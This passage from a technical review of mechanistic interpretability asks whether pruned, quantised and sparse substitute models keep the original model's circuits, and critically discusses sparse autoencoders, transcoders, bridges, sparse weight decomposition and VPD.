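The control also changed the interpretation of other measures. Zhang scored how well important neurons in the last block separate a class from other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 in the dense model, 0.773 after finetuning alone, and 0.791 in the 70%-sparse model trained on labels. Pruning therefore recovered a little of the loss from finetuning, although without the control it would have appeared to make neurons less specific. In a second model, DeiT-B, pruning added to the loss from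 finetuning.

Attribution maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly drive a prediction, gave a different misleading result. A common test deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them, and a faster loss of confidence means a better score for the map. Maps from pruned models scored better on this test, but these models also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels at random. The maps' advantage over random order fell from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.01 in the 90%-sparse model trained on labels.

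### Restoring weights inside the dense circuit

Zhang also tested whether the dense circuits contain what each class depends on. The test reverses part of the pruning:

1. Find the circuit for one class in the dense model.
2. Remove 70% of the model's weights without finetuning.
3. Return some of the removed weights to their original values, choosing only weights that connect two nodes in the circuit.
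4. Measure how much of the drop in the log-probability of the class this reverses.

Restoring a class's own circuit, about 4% of the weights in the model's blocks, undid 93% of the total damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes undid at most 42%. The American alligator class lost the most accuracy, falling from 92% to 48% after pruning, and restoring its circuit brought it back to 92%.

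To check whether the circuit just contained weights that matter to every class, or ones with high pruning scores, Zhang restored weights from outside the circuit, matched to the circuit's weights in number, layer and pruning score. Restoring these weights undid 8% of Wanda's damage, compared with 94% for the circuit's own weights. Zhang also tried five methods that score single weights for a class without using a circuit, and the best of them undid 65%.

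This is good evidence about the parent's circuits because the search never used the pruned model. A mask that worked only through a lucky combination of ablations would not be expected to locate the damage from pruning so well. The result still doesn't identify a unique circuit, since repeated searches find partly different nodes. The pruned models also had not been finetuned. Finetuning might repair the damage through other weights, so a recovered model need not rely on its parent's circuit.

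Classes with larger circuits in the dense model also tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with rank correlations of 0.39 for Wanda and 0.42 for magnitude pruning. After Zhang accounted for other known factors, such as the model's confidence, circuit size clearly improved predictions of this loss for held-out classes under magnitude pruning but not under Wanda.

### Sparse-autoencoder features after pruning

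A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths h, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

h = σ(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The function σ sets many feature strengths to zero. Training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with an added penalty for large strengths. Each column of W_D gives one feature's direction in the model's activation space. Researchers can train one autoencoder on a dense model and another on its pruned copy, then check whether the same directions appear in both.

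Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, did this with three language models at up to 60% sparsity, without finetuning. Their autoencoders kept the 64 strongest features for each token. They counted an original model's feature as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows their survival rates alongside perplexity (lower is better).

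| Model (dense perplexity) | Weights removed | Magnitude: features surviving | Perplexity | Wanda: features surviving | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (64.2) | 30% | 52.1% | 333 | 66.9% | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B (64.2) | 60% | 1.2% | over 1,000,000 | 17.3% | 110,751 |
| Gemma 2 2B (410) | 30% | 21.3% | 2,359 | 79.4% | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (17.7) | 50% | 51.1% | 2,583 | 71.1% | 53.1 |

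Wanda preserved more features in every row. This makes sense because Wanda tends to keep weights that carry strong inputs, so the autoencoder's input activations should change less. But a model can keep many of its features and still predict poorly. Llama's perplexity rose from 17.7 to 2,583 under magnitude pruning, even though half of its features survived. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda kept more features than magnitude pruning but damaged predictions more.

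#### The effect of a shared random seed

A larger problem is that autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points (seeds) shared only about 1–4% of their features. Borobia and colleagues compared dense and pruned models using autoencoders with the same seed. They argue that survival rates of 50–80% must reflect pruning because they are far above the overlap between seeds. The gap could also mean features match mainly because both autoencoders started from the same random directions. Comparing a dense model's autoencoder with a pruned model's autoencoder from a different seed would help to separate the two explanations.

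The shared starting point could also explain their most surprising result, that rarely active features survive best. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that rare features depend on specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disrupt. But a rarely active feature receives fewer updates during training, so it may stay close to its random starting direction in both autoencoders.

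They then ablated the 100 features that matched best and the 100 that matched worst. The effects on the model's predictions were nearly identical, with KL divergences of 0.695 and 0.696 in dense Gemma 3. They concluded that a feature's survival doesn't indicate its importance. But they replaced the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus one feature. The reconstruction missed about 37% of the variance in Gemma 3, so this error could account for most of the KL divergence in both groups. Comparing each result with the result from a reconstruction that keeps every feature would isolate the effect of the ablated one.

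#### Reusing the dense model's autoencoder

Experimenters can avoid matching features by training an autoencoder only on the dense model, then measuring how well it reconstructs the pruned model's activations. Borobia and colleagues found that an existing autoencoder for Gemma 3 failed to explain 1.1% of the variance in the dense model's activations and 2.4% after Wanda removed half of the weights. Yet that pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020, so activations can remain easy to reconstruct even when the model has lost the ability to predict text.

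Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half of the weights from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They then compared sparse autoencoders trained on the original models with ones trained on the pruned models. In layer 12 of the pruned Gemma, the original model's autoencoder explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, and the pruned model's autoencoder explained 88.3%. Pruning a quarter of the weights in the original model's autoencoder hardly changed its result.

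They also ran a more informative test called RAVEL, in which the experimenter changes features to alter one fact, such as a city's country, and checks that other facts stay the same. For a city's country, the old autoencoder scored 0.58 on the residual stream and the new one 0.64. On the MLP output, the old one scored 0.55 and the new one only 0.19. Gupte and colleagues conclude that old autoencoders remain useful after pruning, but the MLP result could also mean that the new autoencoder was trained less well. In either case, the test shows that some of the dense model's features still control the pruned model's answers, but not that the pruned model computes those features in the same way as the dense one.

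### Whether circuit scores tell a compressor what to keep

The restoration test suggests that developers can use a circuit to identify weights that matter for one class. If this held for other tasks, they could score components with a circuit search and prune those with the lowest scores. Seth and colleagues tried this with CircuitKIT, their toolkit for finding and using circuits. They removed 30% of the attention channels and MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The intact model had 75.5% accuracy and a perplexity of 11.05.

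| Method for choosing what to remove | Share of accuracy kept | Resulting accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated change in loss) | 102.7% | 77.5% | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit (learned mask) | 98.6% | 74.4% | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 70.0% | 56.0 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 65.4% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 43.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9% | 39.2% | about 340,000 |
| CD-T (splits activations by relevance) | 50.2% | 37.9% | 1,407 |
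| Magnitude | 50.1% | 37.8% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | 50.1% | 37.8% | about 13,000 |

Taylor, an ordinary pruning method, worked best, though some circuit methods also worked well. Keeping "half" of the accuracy is complete failure here, because guessing would get about 50% of yes-or-no questions right. EAP-IG, the paper's default method for finding circuits, fell below that level despite producing the lowest perplexity.

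Patching faithfulness was a poor guide too. This score measures how well a circuit preserves the behaviour when everything outside it takes values from a corrupted prompt. Across ten selection methods, those with higher faithfulness tended to give lower accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). The result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues report that the direction of the relationship changes between tasks. About half of the pruned models failed completely, so small differences in their accuracy mean little but still affect the ranking. The finding is better read as a reason not to rely on this score than as evidence that faithful circuits make pruning worse.

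One likely reason is that patching, unlike pruning, leaves in place any signal that a component sends identically on every prompt. A circuit can therefore score well without such a component, and a developer who trusts the circuit will delete the component.

#### Quantised models

Quantisation stores a model's numbers at lower precision, so it changes most weights slightly instead of deleting some of them. Seth and colleagues reduced most weights to 3 bits and used scores from nine selection methods to choose a small share of the model to keep at higher precision. Across two models, the accuracy that survived had no clear correlation with faithfulness measured by patching (ρ = +0.23, p = 0.55), but it did correlate with faithfulness measured by removing the components outside the circuit (ρ = +0.73, p = 0.031). The researchers suggest that removing components resembles quantisation errors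 more closely than patching does. The correlation is tentative because they compared only nine methods and tested several correlations.

Lower precision can also affect the search for circuits. *PAHQ* (2025) describes a way to speed up ACDC by running parts of the model at reduced precision. This mixed-precision method made the resulting circuits only slightly less faithful, whereas a simpler method that rounded values to the nearest available number made them much less faithful.

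Neither set of experiments compared the circuits of a quantised model with those of its parent. Counting shared components would not be enough for such a comparison. *PAHQ* cites work by Hanna and colleagues, who found that a circuit can share 90% of its nodes with a hand-made circuit and still have a faithfulness of 0%, because a few missing nodes may be essential.

### Pruning to a single skill

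In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether pruning can extract one skill from a general model. If each skill had its own neurons, a developer could delete the neurons for all the other skills and keep a small specialised model.

Michaud and colleagues first trained small networks on an artificial task. Each basic skill was to decide whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. The networks also learned two harder skills, A and B, which each combined three different basic skills and so covered nine bits. The researchers ablated each neuron to measure its effect on skill A, removed the neurons with the least effect, and briefly trained the network on A again. This training was too short to learn A from scratch, so if the network recovered the skill, that suggested part of the mechanism had survived.

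The two skills were often entangled. Even after the researchers removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing A, a little training often restored some of B. The degree of entanglement varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting point.

They could separate the skills by training on A with an added penalty before pruning:

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

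Each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, so the penalty favours removing whole neurons over shrinking scattered weights. After the penalty was applied, more neurons could be removed without losing A, and B could no longer be recovered at any level of pruning. This is useful for making a specialist, but the penalty reorganises the network before pruning, so the pruned network may keep the skill without keeping the arrangement of neurons that originally produced it.

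Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise in Python code. For a given model size, pruning and then retraining took less data to reach the same loss than distillation or training from scratch. But which components they pruned hardly mattered after retraining. In one comparison, they removed 50% of the MLP neurons and 20% of the residual stream's dimensions. By the time the model pruned by estimated importance had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, a randomly pruned one had reached 1.301.

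They take this as a sign that the features needed for Python are spread across many components. The importance estimates, which came from gradients, may also have been too inaccurate to help. Their correlation with the effects of real ablations was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual stream dimensions, so the choice of dimensions was close to random in both models. Retraining could also have rebuilt whatever either method removed. In Asiaee's vision transformer, random selection gave the highest accuracy after finetuning.

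Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned Llama models only on Python, so it is unclear how many of the original model's other skills the pruned models kept.

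## Sparse substitutes built to match an existing dense model

Developers usually prune or distil a model so that it needs less compute to run, and the copy can be useful even if it doesn't keep the original's mechanism. Other researchers build sparse models to explain a dense model that stays in use. These sparse substitutes have little value unless they compute their answers in the same way as the dense model.

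The methods differ in how closely the substitute must match the dense model. The loosest requires only a similar loss, while the strictest requires the substitute's parts to add up to the dense model's weights.

### Finetuning a model to use sparse attention

In ordinary attention, every token takes at least a little information from every earlier token. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, finetuned GPT-2 and OLMo-7B so that most of these connections carry nothing at all. Each connection has a gate, and the gate from token j to token i opens with probability

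σ(q_i · k_j)

Here q_i is the query at token i, k_j is the key at token j, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target.

The target losses were slightly higher than the original losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. After finetuning, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections, which is far less than one connection per token in each head. OLMo used 0.44%.

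The finetuned models also had smaller circuits. On a task that involved repeating a string of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter, but only 9 in the finetuned model. On other tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, the original models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many connections as the finetuned models' circuits.

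The smaller circuits explain the finetuned models, but not necessarily the originals. Draye and colleagues describe the training as letting a model reorganise its connections, and they tested the finetuned model's loss, behaviour and circuit size, but not whether it kept the original's mechanism. Their toy example shows how much attention can differ between models that give the same answers. They trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers. The one with sparse attention attended to the digits it had to add and, when necessary, the carried digit, while the ordinary one spread information across all the tokens.

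### Transcoders

A transcoder is a closer substitute because it has to reproduce part of the dense model's internal computation. It is a wide network that learns to produce the same output as an MLP block from the same input, with only a few of its hidden units, called features, active at once. A per-layer transcoder replaces one block, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder write to several layers.

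*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that a transcoder's freedom to compute functions that the original block can't is also a weakness, because it may produce the right output by a different method. One sign of this is feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. In the extreme case, it could have a separate feature for every training example and memorise the answers.

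The work cites Ameisen and colleagues, who traced circuits with cross-layer transcoders in 2025, for the point that the mechanistic faithfulness of such methods is not yet fully satisfactory. A related design replaces the features with a sparse mixture of linear transforms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this shows the operations more directly, but the resulting matrices are hard to analyse.

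### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues trained most of their weight-sparse models from scratch, but they also trained some alongside an existing dense model. They placed a "bridge" before each attention block and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. The decoder is a linear map, and the encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values.

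Let d_i and s_i be the dense and sparse activations before block i, f_i the encoder and g_i the decoder. D_i and S_i stand for the rest of the dense and sparse models from block i onwards, and y is the dense model's normal prediction. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training minimises three terms:

- **Matching activations:** Σ_i [NMSE(f_i(d_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), d_i)]
- **Switching from dense to sparse:** Σ_i KL(y, S_i(f_i(d_i)))
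- **Switching from sparse to dense:** Σ_i KL(y, D_i(g_i(s_i)))

NMSE is the mean squared error, adjusted for the size of the activations. The matching term alone could miss a small error in the one direction that determines the answer. The KL terms penalise such an error because one model finishes a computation that the other began.

Ideally, Gao and colleagues would train on every possible mixture of sparse and dense blocks. They used only mixtures that switch between the two models once, which they describe as a first-order approximation. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so only 14 of its 256 (2⁸) possible mixtures meet this condition. Training therefore never includes a sparse block with dense blocks on both sides, where errors from two translations could combine. It also compares the models on ordinary text, so whether they agree under interventions needs a separate test.

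### Steering the dense model through a bridge

To provide such a test, Gao and colleagues found a circuit in the sparse model and chose one of its nodes by hand. The node had to matter when they ablated it and appear to represent a feature of interest. They then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model:

change in dense activations = strength × (target value − current value) × r

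The two values are those of the chosen node in the sparse model, and r is the node's row in the bridge. A strength of 0 changes nothing, and 1 makes the full change.

They tried this on two tasks in the same four-layer dense model, with a different sparse model for each:

- **Quotation marks:** The chosen node indicated whether a string had opened with a single or double quote. Gao and colleagues gave the model a double-quoted string and moved the node towards its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.
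- **Colons:** Python needs a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". The chosen node was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. On a prompt ending in "return True", moving the node towards its "while True" value made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, although the effect was weaker.

In both cases, a change designed in the sparse model had the expected effect in the dense one, which is better evidence than similar outputs. This suggests that the bridge maps to directions that the dense model's later layers respond to. It doesn't establish that the dense model computes the feature in the same way, or even that it normally uses those directions. Changing the "carry the one" signal that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama also changed the answer as predicted, yet ablating the signal hardly affected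 the model's accuracy. Ablating the mapped directions in the dense model would be a useful next step.

Another limitation is that Gao and colleagues chose the nodes by hand, so two successes can't establish how often an arbitrary node would transfer. They call the work preliminary and suggest that studying a behaviour such as deception or refusal in a frontier model could take fewer resources with a bridged model that covers only a narrow set of inputs involving that behaviour.

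### Writing a weight matrix as two sparse ones

Bridges require training a second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead rewrite the dense model's weight matrices. They approximate a matrix W by the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero:

W ≈ AB

Column A_i of A and the matching row B_i of B form unit i. For an input h, the unit calculates z_i = hA_i and adds z_iB_i to the output. Because of the zeros in A and B, each unit reads from only some inputs and writes to only some outputs.

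The method chooses A and B to minimise

E[‖hW − hAB‖²], with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

The average is over activations from a small sample of text. At a sparsity of 50%, K is half the number of weights in W. The output matrix of an MLP block in GPT-2 small has about 2.36 million weights, so its two factors together would have about 1.18 million nonzero entries. Finding the best factors exactly is impractical, so Yan and colleagues use a method from model compression that adjusts one factor at a time while holding the other fixed.

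#### Keeping and ablating units

To find a circuit, they rank the units by a gradient estimate of their effect on a task and take a set S from the top of the ranking. They then use mean ablation to test whether S is sufficient and necessary, scoring the substitute by its average logit difference. In the "keep" test, they ablate every unit outside S, and sufficiency is the remaining score divided by the substitute's score with all units intact. In the "ablate" test, they ablate S, and necessity is the fall in score.

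Both tests compare the circuit with the substitute, not with the dense model. Suppose the dense model scores 4, the complete substitute 3 and the circuit 2.7. The circuit's sufficiency is 90%, although it reaches only 67.5% of the dense model's score. Yan and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing methods only when their substitutes' losses on ordinary text are within 0.001 of each other. But substitutes with the same average loss can still differ on a particular task.

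#### Results from one matrix to a whole model

They first replaced one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small. Their method came close to the original loss after a few thousand tokens, while the trained alternatives, including transcoders, needed about a million. At matched loss, its circuits for the IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation and pronoun tasks also had fewer connections. The same pattern held for one matrix in each of three Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) and in Qwen3.5-27B. In these comparisons, the method used less than 1% of the data that the trained alternatives needed.

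Counting connections favours this method, as it does weight-sparse models. A unit connected to every input and output of the GPT-2 matrix has 3,840 connections. Yan and colleagues report that their circuits also needed fewer units, so the way of counting doesn't explain the whole advantage.

Replacing a single matrix is an easy test of faithfulness, since the rest of the network is still the dense model. Later layers may also compensate for errors in the new matrix, as they do after an ablation. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small:

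| Model with 26.77 million nonzero weights | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised GPT-2 | 4.19 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Factorised GPT-2 after finetuning | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2.884 billion tokens | 3.45 |

The finetuning adjusted only the nonzero values. On Greater-Than and pronouns, the factorised model's circuits were about as good as those from the sparse model trained from scratch. On the other two tasks, the factorised model's circuits remained effective, while ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch hardly lowered its score, or even raised it.

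However, finetuning trained the substitute to predict the text rather than to match the dense GPT-2. The fall in loss from 3.90 to 3.44 therefore doesn't show that the substitute moved closer to the original's mechanism, because it could have learned other ways to make the same predictions.

### What the closeness of the weights adds

If AB equalled W exactly, it would give the same output as W on every input. Close weights can therefore support a stronger claim than equal loss, which is only an average over some sample of text. But AB was not very close to W at high sparsity. At 75% sparsity, the error was 41.5% of the size of W.

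Yan and colleagues also made a version that ignores activations and minimises only the difference between AB and W. At the same sparsity, it lowered the error to 36.6%, but the version fitted to activations had the lower loss when sparsity was high. To see how this can happen, suppose one approximation has an error of 1 in a direction where inputs typically have a size of 10, so its output is wrong by 10. Another has an error of 3 where inputs typically have a size of 1, so its output is wrong by 3. The second is further from W but behaves more like it on typical inputs, though the ranking could reverse on unusual ones.

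Even an exact match would not show which units the model really uses. As controls, Yan and colleagues factorised the GPT-2 matrix in two ways that reproduce it exactly, one using singular value decomposition and the other using random directions. These factorisations divide the same computation into entirely different units. Their circuits needed more connections than the sparse ones, which shows that sparsity makes circuits smaller but not that the sparse units are the ones the model really uses.

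Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their units aren't unique and may depend on the text sample, the starting point and the level of sparsity. They also acknowledge that matching the average loss doesn't guarantee that the sparse model agrees with the dense model on every input.

### Splitting the weights into parts that add up to the original

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* addresses both problems by making the parts add up to the original weights and requiring them to pass much stricter ablation tests. The method, developed mainly at the company Goodfire, is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

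W = Σ_c U_cV_cᵀ + Δ

Each part U_cV_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix that measures the activation along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along another, U_c. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. The remainder, Δ, is any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its parts.

The researchers want the parts to have four properties:

| Property | Requirement | How training encourages it |
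|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the parameters | The parts add up to the original weights | Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps Δ small |
| Minimal | Each input needs as few parts as possible | A penalty for every part counted as needed |
| Mechanistically faithful | Any set containing the needed parts gives the original output | Penalties for changes in the output under random and worst-case ablations |
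| Simple | Each part does as little as possible | The rank-one form, and an extra penalty for parts that many tokens need |

A rank-one part is not necessarily simple, because it can still do two unrelated jobs, for instance one when its input is positive and another when it is negative.

#### How the method decides which parts an input needs

A separate transformer, the causal importance function, reads the dense model's activations and gives every part a value g between 0 and 1 at each token. The ablation test multiplies the part by a number m anywhere from g to 1. If g is 1, the part stays at full strength. If g is 0.3, the test can reduce it to any strength down to 30%, and if g is 0, the test can remove it completely. For Δ, g is always 0, so the model also has to work without Δ.

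The method applies both random and worst-case multipliers and measures the KL divergence from the dense model's normal predictions. Training adjusts the parts and the importance function together to keep this divergence low while minimizing the number of parts marked as needed.

If a decomposition only had to work with all the unneeded parts switched off, it could consist of a separate part for each training input, with only that part marked as needed, and reproduce every output like a lookup table. VPD prevents this by leaving some of the parts marked as unneeded switched on, so the parts made for other inputs would interfere with the output.

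The same group had developed two earlier versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced the search for sparsely used parts that sum to a network's weights. Stochastic parameter decomposition scaled better and tested the parts with random ablations. Both focused mainly on toy models. VPD's main additions are the adversarial search and the penalty for parts that are needed for many tokens.

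### The test on a 67-million-parameter model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 parts across its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but training used only about 10,000. An average token needed 205 of them.

The table shows how well the model predicted text with different parts in place, always without Δ. The last column shows how much computing power the original model's training had used when it reached the same loss.

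| Parts in place | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

All the parts together reproduce the original model well, but the 205 that the method selects for a typical token leave out a noticeable share of what the model learned.

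Worst-case ablation was much more damaging. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160, when the predictions had little in common with the original model's. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore matter a great deal, and the researchers' decomposition only partly meets their standard of mechanistic faithfulness. They expect a better search during training to help, although they don't consider complete robustness necessary.

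### Why milder ablation can mislead

After the decomposition, the researchers looked for the circuits behind individual predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They searched for the circuit behind this prediction twice, once with random and worst-case ablations and once by removing everything outside the circuit.

| Probability of "her" | 6-part circuit (simple removal) | 150-part circuit (random and worst-case) |
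|---|---|---|
| Everything else removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Everything else reduced at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Everything else reduced in the worst way found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is incomplete, but only the worst-case test shows this, since random ablations gave it a score of 0.969. It otherwise looks like a good explanation. Four of its parts carry information about the princess's gender to the word "lost", and the other two respond to that verb and raise the scores of pronouns. The circuit also works for "The lady lost her crown".

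According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the six parts are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress the routes to other words. The researchers think many circuits in earlier work have the same flaw, because most search methods don't use adversarially chosen ablations. The circuits that Gao and colleagues and Yan and colleagues extracted may have it too, since both groups relied on mean ablation.

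At least one of the six parts matters in the full model, because removing it alone changed the top prediction to "his". The six-part circuit is better seen as a correct but incomplete account. The 150-part circuit is also incomplete, since the worst-case search still lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. With everything else removed, both circuits gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did, partly because the search that found them rewarded a high probability for the right word rather than agreement with the full model's 0.586.

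### Mechanisms that are active on every token

VPD favours parts that few tokens need, but the researchers give an example from their model to show that it can also find a mechanism the model uses almost all the time. Several heads in the model's second attention layer attend strongly to the previous token, and VPD traced this behaviour to one query part and one key part. The importance function rated the query part as needed on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%.

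When the researchers ablated the query parts in that layer one by one, only ablating this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing its interaction with the key part had the same effect in every head that had attended to recent tokens. Researchers studying individual heads would have had to describe this as several separate mechanisms.

The objection is stronger for a layer with many such mechanisms. If all of them are active on every token, their pattern of use gives the method no basis for separating them. The developers accept that the method would struggle here, but expect the mechanisms to be much easier to separate when they are not always active.

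### How the substitutes compare

The researchers compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks of their model at once. When each method used its standard training objective, VPD had a lower loss for the same number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting those parts. This comparison favoured VPD because it is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each block separately. When the methods used the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, but it was more robust when the test differed from the training objective.

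The evidence on feature splitting is clearer. When the researchers gave VPD between half and four times the original number of parts, it used about the same number each time. Larger transcoders used more features, and a check of the features' directions confirmed that the transcoders were splitting existing features rather than finding new ones.

Yan and colleagues obtained less favourable results for VPD, finding that its circuits need more connections. However, they tested a variant that learns to reproduce a matrix's output instead of the model's predictions. They used it because the original version, applied to a single GPT-2 matrix, never came close enough to the dense model's loss for a fair comparison of circuits. Smaller circuits may also be less complete, so having fewer connections is not necessarily better.

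| Substitute | What it has to match | Limitation its developers acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Bridged sparse model | Activations before each block, and final predictions | Mean ablation can't fully establish that its circuits are faithful |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | The output of each matrix on sample text | Its units aren't unique, and it may differ from the dense model on some inputs |
| VPD | The weights themselves, and predictions under ablation | It fails against a strong search for harmful ablations |

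### Editing the dense model through its parts

A substitute's units should also allow predictable changes to the dense model. Yan and colleagues used the reading direction of one unit to edit a matrix in the original GPT-2. After "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, with almost no effect on seven unrelated prompts. Edits based on a random unit had larger side effects for a similar change. But an edit built from the activation on the "opposite of up" prompt, with no decomposition, worked better than the unit-based edit. The unit-based edit's success is therefore weak evidence that the unit is a natural part of GPT-2.

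VPD's parts are pieces of the dense model's weights, so editing a part edits the dense model directly. The researchers found a part that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model would complete the face with "o", for surprise. The edit worked, with little effect on other text.

They compared the edit with LoRA, a common finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the edit. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them. Editing the pronoun after "The princess lost" would be a harder test, because that prediction depends on about 150 parts.
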